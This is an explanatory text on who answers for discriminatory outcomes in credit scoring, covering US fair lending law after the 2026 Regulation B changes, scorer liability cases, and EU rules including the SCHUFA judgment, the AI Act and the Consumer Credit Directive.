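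Extra lending is more likely to help a group if the score underestimates its creditworthiness. In the Federal Reserve's data, recent immigrants defaulted less often than their scores predicted, so some of those just below the cut-off were better risks than they appeared. Black borrowers defaulted more often than predicted, which under the model is a reason for more caution about extra lending to them.

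The model covers only one round of lending, and the only effect of a loan it includes is the change in the borrower's score. A borrower who can drive to a better job may gain from a car loan even if they later miss payments. Refusal also does the applicant no harm in the model, but someone with a thin file who never gets a loan may never build a credit record. But a default may also harm a borrower more than the drop in score reflects, since Blattner and Nelson found that scores are less accurate for people who have defaulted before.

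Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the cut-off that raises the protected group's average score the most while keeping the loss of profit within a limit. If the penalty for default is 100 points, that cut-off would be close to 660 in the running example, and the bank would still refuse almost 40% of the good payers in group b.

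## Who answers for the outcome in the United States

US law mostly holds a bank responsible if its approvals differ between groups, with or without a correction. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids "any creditor" to discriminate against an applicant. It defines a creditor as anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or who regularly arranges for someone else to do so. The definition also covers a company that acquires a loan from the original lender and takes part in the credit decision. A bank that makes car loans is therefore a creditor, but a company that only sells the bank a score ordinarily is not.

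Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions. For the ban on discrimination, the definition also covers companies that regularly refer applicants to lenders, so a score vendor that also ran a loan comparison site could be a creditor in that role. A vendor that returns "approve" or "decline" instead of a number comes closer to participating in the decision. In either case, the bank remains a creditor too.

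### What credit reporting law asks of the bureaus

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make each person's report as accurate as possible. People can see their files and get a score with the main factors that lowered it. If someone disputes an entry, the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it can't verify.

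These duties protect individuals and don't require similar results for different groups. A bureau that records every missed payment correctly has met its duty of accuracy, even if the resulting score predicts poorly for people with thin files. A dispute can remove a collection item that belongs to someone else, but it can't change the weight of collection items in the model.

When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Act also requires the lender to tell them which bureau supplied the report. The lender must add that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it.

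### Rules for using someone else's score

Regulation B lets a lender use a scoring system obtained from another company. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, be designed to evaluate creditworthiness, use accepted statistical methods, and be revalidated periodically.

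The commentary reprinted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that amended the regulation, makes the lender responsible for validating the scoring system on its own data. A new lender may start with a score built on other lenders' loans, but it must validate the score once it has enough experience of its own.

The commentary suggests two checks. One is to calculate the delinquency rate in each score range. The other is to compare recent applicants with those on whom the lender validated the system, for which analysts often use the population stability index:

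$$PSI = \sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of earlier applicants in score band $k$ and $p_k$ is the share of recent ones. Suppose the shares in three bands were 20%, 30% and 50% and are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is then 0.06, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 is a minor change.

Neither check tests for discrimination. If the two groups in the first invented example swapped score distributions, group a's approval rate would fall from 80% to 50%, but the index would stay at zero. A score can also rank all borrowers well while underestimating one group. But a bank that already has the validation table and an estimate of each borrower's group can use them to draw the calibration curves.

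A lender may use age as a predictive factor in a system that meets the four conditions, as long as the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The commentary forbids using any other protected trait as a variable. It lets lenders favour elderly applicants, whom the regulation defines as people aged 62 or over, so a lower cut-off for them is one group-based correction that the regulation permits.

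### Giving reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an application must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The 2026 changes left this duty in place, as NCLC notes. The lender usually relies on the short list of reasons supplied with the score, but it is responsible for the notice even though it can't check how the scorer chose those reasons.

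Some corrections would make the notice awkward to write. If a bank used a lottery to choose among applicants who scored between 580 and 740, "too many recent inquiries" would not fully explain why one of them was refused. The bank would have to give an even more awkward explanation to someone refused because their group had a higher cut-off.

### What bank supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models, including bought-in ones. They accepted that vendors may keep parts of their methods secret, but expected banks to ask for the vendor's test results, compare the model's predictions with outcomes on their own loans, and plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. In 2023, the two agencies and the FDIC added in joint guidance that using an outside company does not reduce a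 bank's responsibility.

Agencies can replace guidance more easily than regulations, so a bank has to check which version its supervisor currently applies.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised that a lender could break the Act without intending to discriminate. Its commentary, which NCLC reproduces, called this the "effects test". The test followed the same three steps as the disparate impact claim described earlier.

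A plaintiff suing the bank in the running example might have started with the adverse impact ratio of 0.63. The bank would have shown that the score predicts repayment on its own loans. The plaintiff could then have pointed to the invented rival score, which halved the gap in true positive rates and increased profit before any extra fee. The bank couldn't have avoided responsibility by saying it had not designed the score, because it had chosen which score to buy and where to set the cut-off.

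The new rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that trait. Most of the about 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, but the CFPB adopted it without substantive change.

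Other federal agencies have also retreated from disparate impact enforcement, following an April 2025 executive order against this kind of liability. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that year. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, August 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many non-bank lenders, has also stopped enforcing such claims.

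### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB bases its case against disparate impact claims mainly on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact in laws that refer to an action's consequences as well as its motive. Federal employment law, for example, forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, but doesn't mention effects. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional committee reports to conclude that the Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB thinks those reports can't make up for the lack of such language in the Act.

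The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" already refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used it that way in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact. Congress had that case in mind when it extended the Act to race in 1976. The CFPB replies that the statute in *Griggs* said "because of" and that the Court used the two phrases interchangeably. If so, the phrase alone doesn't settle the question for either side.

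The 2015 housing case *Inclusive Communities* is harder for the agency to explain. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, points out that the Court recognised disparate impact even under the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages and similar transactions. That section forbids people in the business "to discriminate" because of race and, like the credit Act, doesn't mention effects.

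The CFPB answers that the housing section also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless unless considering a neutral factor could otherwise be illegal. The credit Act's exemptions cover different conduct, such as asking about an applicant's marital status, which would otherwise risk a claim of disparate treatment. The statutes do differ here, but the agency itself concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its reading of the housing section, so it's hard to say how much that reading depended on the exemption.

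A smaller dispute concerns punitive damages, which depend partly on how far a lender's violation was intentional. The CFPB's opponents infer that some violations must be unintentional, while the CFPB thinks the phrase may refer to degrees of intent, including recklessness. The provision makes sense whether or not the Act covers disparate impact, because a lender can also break the Act by accidentally failing to send a notice on time.

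Opponents also argue that Congress accepted the effects test by leaving it alone for decades. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives little weight to failed bills. It also contrasts the case law with that under the Fair Housing Act, where all nine federal appeals courts that had considered disparate impact had accepted it before Congress amended that Act in 1988. Under the credit Act, the agency counts two appeals courts that found disparate impact liability with little analysis, one of them in a ruling that the Supreme Court later vacated on other grounds, and two that merely assumed it.

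The CFPB has a constitutional concern too. It fears that lenders will balance outcomes by race to avoid disparate impact claims, and so treat similar applicants differently, as a lender using group cut-offs would. But it also objects that the effects test compels lenders to analyse their policies by protected group and potentially change the outcomes, and this objection applies to much more than group cut-offs.

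### The lawsuits

Courts ultimately decide what the Act means, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether they will agree with the agency. An applicant refused a car loan can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act, but would have to persuade a court to reject the agency's interpretation. Lenders have some protection for what they do while the rule is in force, because the Act shields those that rely in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down.

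Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Apart from the dispute over the text, they argue that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, including the Thanksgiving holiday, and skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. They also claim that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds the post unlawfully. The CFPB says the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time. It says the small-business review was unnecessary because the rule would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small firms.

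The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* says the suit widens an ongoing legal battle. When the agency issued the rule, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that litigation could take years. The first suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds.

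Two of the plaintiffs in the first suit, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis, and SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. They say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back. They have an interest in the outcome, but they are also well placed to notice a fall in demand.

### Special purpose credit programmes

The rule also largely closed a legal route to group-based lending. The Act exempts special purpose credit programmes, which can be limited to people who share a protected trait. Under the old regulation, a bank could set up such a programme for people who would probably be refused credit, or pay more for it, under its usual standards. The bank in the running example might have used such a programme to offer group b a cut-off of 620, with a written plan explaining whom the programme served and how.

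For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special-purpose credit programme. They can still use other protected traits, such as religion, but only if they have evidence that each borrower would be refused credit because of that trait without the programme. A lender that had such evidence would come close to admitting that its ordinary lending discriminated. The lender's plan for the programme must also explain why one that ignored protected traits could not meet the same need.

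The CFPB kept the separate exemptions for non-profit programmes and programmes authorised by law. It has since withdrawn its 2020 advice to lenders on setting up programmes, calling it "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, as Volkova reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

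A lender does not need this exemption to offer small first loans to everyone with a thin file, because no protected trait decides who qualifies.

### What lenders still have to worry about

The change to Regulation B matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has upheld disparate impact claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but the department cannot overturn the Court's decision about the statute.

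| | Car loan, credit card or personal loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The same Act and the Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact under federal law | Not recognised by Regulation B since 21 July 2026; a court could disagree | Fair Housing Act |
| Disparate impact under state law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen enforcement, as Place reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

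In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used automated models. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

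The case is a warning to lenders that buy scores, because the state held Earnest responsible for using a number that someone else calculates, a college's default rate. Earnest could see that input and remove it, but a bank that cannot see inside a bought-in score might have to stop using the whole score.

Lenders are fighting some of the state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block New Jersey's new disparate impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Whether the rule conflicts with federal law depends on whether choosing a score for its smaller racial gap is itself disparate treatment, which is unsettled.

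### Less pressure to correct, and the same ban on group cut-offs

A car lender in a state without its own disparate impact law now faces little risk from federal regulators if it leaves a large gap alone, but closing the gap with a lower cut-off for one race would break a ban that the agencies still enforce.

The new wording on proxies also creates a risk for corrections that avoid using race directly. It covers criteria designed with the intention of "advantaging" people because of a protected trait, as well as disadvantaging them. If a bank lowered its cut-off in certain neighbourhoods because many Black applicants live there, a regulator could argue that the neighbourhood is an intentional proxy for race, even though the bank wanted to help. The same argument would apply to the bias score.

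The rule did not ban measuring disparities, and Regulation B still has provisions for lenders that test themselves. But when some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy methods to estimate the make-up of their applicant pool, it declined to add anything to the regulation. It said the guidance they needed would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had no authority over the other laws for which they also needed the analysis.

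Lenders still have good reasons to measure. A mortgage lender needs the results to defend itself against a housing discrimination claim, and a lender in Massachusetts may have to show them to the attorney general. A calibration curve can also show that a lender is refusing good borrowers, which affects its profits whatever the law requires.

### Can an applicant sue the scorer?

The best-known attempt to hold a scorer liable is a housing lawsuit against SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords scores for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, was refused a flat after SafeRent's report recommended declining her. She and other plaintiffs argued that the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the value of vouchers, which cover much of the rent.

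SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the main housing discrimination claims proceed. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory or whether SafeRent was liable.

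A similar case in Connecticut went to trial and ended differently. CoreLogic, another screening company, had flagged a disabled man's criminal record when his mother asked to move him into her flat. In 2023, the judge rejected the housing discrimination claims against CoreLogic, largely because the landlord had chosen which kinds of record to screen for and had made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed.

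*Louis v. SafeRent* is hard to apply to car loans or credit cards because the statutes are worded differently. The Fair Housing Act's section on sales and rentals makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race, and doesn't limit that ban to landlords. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to "any creditor", so a plaintiff would first have to show that the company supplying the score is one.

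The answer is less clear for mortgages. The Fair Housing Act's section on lending covers people and firms "whose business includes engaging in residential real estate-related transactions", which might include a vendor that builds automated underwriting for mortgage lenders. A bureau that sells the same general score for every kind of credit has a good argument that it isn't covered.

SafeRent's report also differed from a typical credit score because it recommended a decision. A credit bureau usually sends a number to a bank that chooses its own cut-off, so in that respect it is more like CoreLogic. The argument for holding the vendor liable is stronger if it recommends the cut-off or returns a decision that the bank follows automatically.

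State law may reach further. New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, for instance, also applies to anyone who aids or abets a violation. A plaintiff might use that provision to sue a scorer that knew its product was causing unlawful refusals, but selling a general-purpose score would probably not be enough to make the scorer liable. For now, an applicant with a discrimination claim will usually have to sue the lender, and whether the lender can recover any of the cost from the scorer depends on their contract.

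## Who answers for the outcome in the European Union

EU law places more duties on companies that produce credit scores than US law does. US applicants can rarely sue these companies, because federal credit law covers creditors. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision about the applicant, even if a bank ultimately decides whether to lend. The bank remains responsible for its own decisions, and a new directive on consumer credit has added to its duties since November 2026.

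### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau and holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to list the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

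The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. Her case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It would not apply to SCHUFA if the lender alone had made a decision.

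In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU explained what would go wrong if SCHUFA's credit score did not count as a decision. People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would have made no decision. The lender might owe it, but lenders generally don't have it, so nobody could fulfil OQ's right.

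The CJEU therefore read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. The score had a significant effect on OQ because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

### What the judgment requires of the scorer

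The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company making it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The contract exception suits a bank better than a bureau, because the applicant wants a contract with the bank. Getting explicit consent from millions of people would be difficult, so in practice a bureau needs a law that authorises the decision.

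That law must let people demand human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. According to the CJEU, it must also require the scorer to use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects. The US rules on the accuracy of credit files contain no comparable duty.

### How strongly a lender relies on the score

The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Its only benchmark is the finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender can calculate the equivalent figure from its own records, as the share of applicants below its cut-off $c$ whom it refuses:

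$$P(D=0 \mid S<c)$$

The bank in the running example refuses everyone who scores below 660, so its refusal rate for that group is 100%. With the second review described earlier, it approves 145 of the 860 applicants below 660, and the rate falls to 83%. It is unclear whether that is low enough. The bank approves 56% of applicants who score from 620 up to 660, so the score no longer determines the outcome for them, but it still does for everyone below 620. The answer might therefore differ between two applicants to the same bank.

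A bank that also rejects some high scorers, perhaps because their income is too low, would probably still count as relying strongly on the score, because OQ's complaint was that a low score was enough for a refusal.

The scorer's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score. The same score can count as a decision at a bank with a strict cut-off, but only as an input at one that weighs it against income. Scorers have an incentive to make lenders promise not to rely on the score alone, although such a promise would do little to protect them if the lender's records showed otherwise.

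The judgment does not relieve the bank of responsibility either. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, so a bank whose software rejects applicants without human involvement is also making one.

### Germany's new scoring law

When OQ sued, section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act regulated how companies used scores but not how bureaus created them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this satisfied the GDPR, and the CJEU left that court to decide. The government proposed a reform in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (2024), but the bill did not become law. Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports that parliament passed a replacement, section 37a, on 17 April 2026 as part of a consumer credit act.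 The new section took effect on 20 November.

Section 37a, set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), authorises automated scoring and covers both creating and using scores. But it bans a list of inputs: sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health, as well as age, sex, name, address, social media data, and payments into and out of bank accounts. The old law allowed address data if the scorer also used other data and notified the person. The scorer must be able to show that each remaining input matters for the prediction.

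People can ask the scorer which of their data and which criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, how informative the score is, and who received it. They can also challenge a decision based on the score and have a human make it.

Some of the corrections described earlier conflict with these bans. Section 37a is not limited to credit bureaus, so a German bank that adds a cash-flow measure to its own scorecard would use a prohibited input. Recalibrating a score separately for men and women would also use banned data. A loan officer who looks at bank statements during a second review is probably not creating a score, but the law is too new for courts to have settled such questions.

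Section 37a limits what goes into a score but does not require anyone to compare results between groups. Read strictly, it could prevent a scorer from building an age-neutral model like the Federal Reserve's, which required data on age.

Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital companies, criticised the ban on address data for having no exceptions and said the draft failed to create legal certainty. SCHUFA had meanwhile changed its method, introducing a new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas counts this among the most significant changes to German consumer credit scoring in recent years.

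### What an applicant can find out

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much a scorer must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. The scorer told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her even suggested that her credit was very good.

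An Austrian court ordered a proper explanation, and a dispute followed over what that meant. An expert appointed by a second court wanted the scorer to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

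The CJEU held that applicants have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A scorer might tell an applicant with a score of 645 that half as much credit card debt would have raised it to 665, but only the lender can add that its cut-off was 660.

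If a lender corrects the score before using it, the applicant presumably needs to know about the correction too. Otherwise, someone in group a who scores 665 and is refused after recalibration would receive an explanation of a score that didn't determine the outcome.

A scorer can no longer refuse to explain a score simply by invoking trade secrecy. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the applicant's rights and decides how much to disclose. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because these interests must be weighed case by case.

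Both judgments give rights to applicants, not lenders, so a bank cannot use them to obtain the model, its weights or its error rates by group.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act also covers credit scoring. It classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as "high-risk", which makes them subject to special rules. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt.

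Most of these rules apply either to the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, or to the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked. The main duties are:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
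| Information | Write technical documentation and instructions for use, including accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Follow the instructions and tell applicants that it uses the system |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to do so |
| Operation | Monitor the system after sale and correct faults | Monitor it and report risks to the provider |
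| Impact on rights | Manage risks to fundamental rights | Assess the impact before first use |

Deployers of credit scoring systems must carry out an impact assessment, although most private companies don't have to. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, and set out what the deployer will do if that harm occurs.

A bank that buys a credit score may not be the deployer of the system that produces it, according to an example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In the example, a credit agency deploys the scoring system itself and passes the results to a company that decides on loans. The system is still high-risk, but the agency is the deployer. On that reading, a bank that receives only the score does not have the deployer's duties and is not entitled to the instructions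 for use, including any figures they give for particular groups.

A bank that runs a vendor's software itself is clearly a deployer. If it feeds the bought-in score into its own AI model, it is also the provider of that model. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would also treat several linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a bank could not escape the rules by splitting its scoring into small parts. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

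### Does a correction make the lender a provider?

A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose.

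Moving a cut-off almost certainly doesn't count as modifying the scorer's system, because the system produces the same score as before and scorers expect lenders to choose their own cut-offs. Setting separate cut-offs for each group doesn't change the system either, even if it breaks other laws.

Recalibration is harder to classify. The bank fits a function to its own loans to produce a new number representing a person's creditworthiness, which matches how the Commission's draft describes establishing a credit score. If the function counts as an AI system, the bank is its provider because the bank built it, even though the bureau's model is unchanged. A two-parameter curve such as Platt scaling may be too simple to count, since the Act is meant to exclude basic data processing. The Commission has to issue guidelines on when the role of provider passes to another company, and a bank would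 be wise to check them before it recalibrates.

A lender that became a provider would gain rights that an ordinary buyer of scores does not have. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing.

### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

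Even then, the rules will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A scorer that sells the same model in 2029 as in 2026 could therefore remain exempt, and so could banks that use it. This gives scorers a reason to put off improvements.

The amendments also let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, which the original Act allowed only for providers of high-risk systems. Deployers may do this only if no other data would work, and they must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision does not require them to run such tests.

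A bank that buys its score may not be able to rely on the permission at all if it only receives a number and is not a deployer. If it is a deployer, it still can't send its applicants' ethnic data to the scorer for a joint audit. A European bank can more easily test for disparities by age and sex, because these are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

### The new Consumer Credit Directive

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 places its main duties on the lender. Member states had to turn it into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026, as the Austrian Parliament notes. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

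Article 6 forbids lenders to discriminate against people living legally in the EU because of their nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. These grounds include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Article 18 bars lenders from using sensitive data or social networks to assess creditworthiness.

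Article 18 also gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment involves automated processing of their data. They can ask the lender to explain the assessment, including its logic and risks, and to review its decision. This right is broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, since it applies even if a loan officer made the decision and the score was only one factor.

To explain the score's logic, the lender depends on what the scorer is willing to provide. The CJEU worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, but the applicant can now also turn to the scorer if the lender relied strongly on the score.

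### Group cut-offs under EU equality law

EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Directive 2000/43 forbids both kinds in access to goods and services, including loans, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113 does the same for sex.

A lower cut-off for one ethnic group or sex is direct discrimination against everyone else who scores between the two cut-offs. Showing that separate cut-offs predict repayment better is unlikely to be a defence. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exemption that let insurers go on charging men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. A bank that set separate cut-offs for men and women because the score predicts their repayment differently would face a similar objection.

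Both directives let member states take positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages, but a bank would need support in national law. The CJEU has also set limits in employment cases. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave preference to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. Approving someone in group b with a score of 630 while refusing someone in group a with 650 looks similar, at least if a given score indicates the same credit risk in both groups.

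The GDPR adds another obstacle for ethnic origin. Automated decisions may use such data only with the applicant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The AI Act's new permission to use such data to correct bias would be hard to rely on as that law, because it requires the bank to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, whereas group cut-offs need the ethnic origin of every new applicant. Permission to process the data also doesn't make it lawful to treat applicants differently.

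The rules on indirect discrimination give lenders a reason to reduce disparities by neutral means. A practice that puts an ethnic group or one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. As under the former US effects test, a bank would struggle to show that its current score is necessary if another score served it equally well with a smaller disparity.

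Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the lender. The CJEU went further in *Danfoss* (1989), where an employer's pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell why individuals earned what they did. After the workers showed that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. If courts applied the same reasoning to lending, a bank that couldn't explain its score would have to justify a gap between groups with evidence from its own loans.

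## What a lender can obtain from the scorer

Many faults that a lender can't repair lie in the model or its data, which only the scorer can change. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria would encourage better models and data by moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. If a profit-maximising lender's score predicts poorly for a small group, good payers in that group miss out on loans, and the lender has little reason to identify them. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good payers in that group as in others. If it can't tell them from defaulters, it makes bad loans and loses money, and it can reduce those losses by predicting better.

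The running example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose a better score gave group b the same error rates as group a at every cut-off. A bank with no fairness requirement and a single cut-off of 660 would see its profit rise by $8,000, from $202,000 to $210,000. A bank that must satisfy equal opportunity would gain $28,000, from $182,000 to $210,000, and one that must satisfy separation would gain $42,000. Separation also gives a stronger incentive to improve predictions for small groups, because one poorly predicted group, however small, limits the lender's decisions about everyone.

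### When the lender pays but only the scorer can improve the model

The argument assumes that whoever uses the prediction can also improve it. A bank that buys its score could gain $28,000 from a better one, but it can't work on the model. The scorer can, but it may earn the same fee whether or not the bank's loans in group b are repaid.

The scorer has an incentive to improve its score only if it can charge more for a better one or might lose customers without one. Suppose an improvement costs $2 million and every customer resembles this bank. With no fairness requirement, the scorer would need at least 250 customers to cover that cost, even if each paid the full amount the improvement was worth to it. If all the customers had to satisfy equal opportunity, 72 would be enough.

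Lenders must also be able to tell which score is better for a group, and have another score to switch to. VantageScore is a joint product of the three US bureaus, so a bank that buys it can't get a different model by changing bureaus. A lender that sells its loans may have to use the score its buyers require. Since the scorer would sell the improved model to everyone, each lender would prefer that others pay for it.

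A lender may have cheaper options than paying the scorer. In the running example, a second review using the bank's own data raised profit by $18,500. Federal pressure on US lenders has also fallen, so the scorer probably has only a weak incentive to cooperate. The incentive would be stronger if many lenders faced the same requirement and could easily switch to another score.

### Reports, reasons and notice of changes

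Until then, a lender has to negotiate for most of the information it wants. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that contracts for AI systems cover known limitations, validation results, audit rights, model updates and support when the contract ends.

The simplest request is for the scorer's validation results by group, including AUC and default rates in each score band. These can show, for a much wider population than the lender's own borrowers, whether the score ranks one group's applicants less accurately. But the scorer chooses the sample and the definition of default, and it may not know people's race. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) found in *ZK-SR117* that an extreme placeholder code in their US mortgage application data had distorted their fairness measure. A useful validation report would therefore also explain how the scorer cleaned its data.

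A credit bureau could also report how applicants the lender refused repaid other lenders. Blattner and Nelson used this as a rough substitute for the repayment outcomes the lender never observes.

The lender already receives reason codes and can count them by group. If having too few accounts is the main reason for 40% of refusals in group b but only 15% in group a, thin files are a likely cause of the gap. But the codes only rank the reasons and don't show how many points each one took off, so the same first reason may have lowered one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 60. The comparison would be much more informative if the lender also had the points for each reason.

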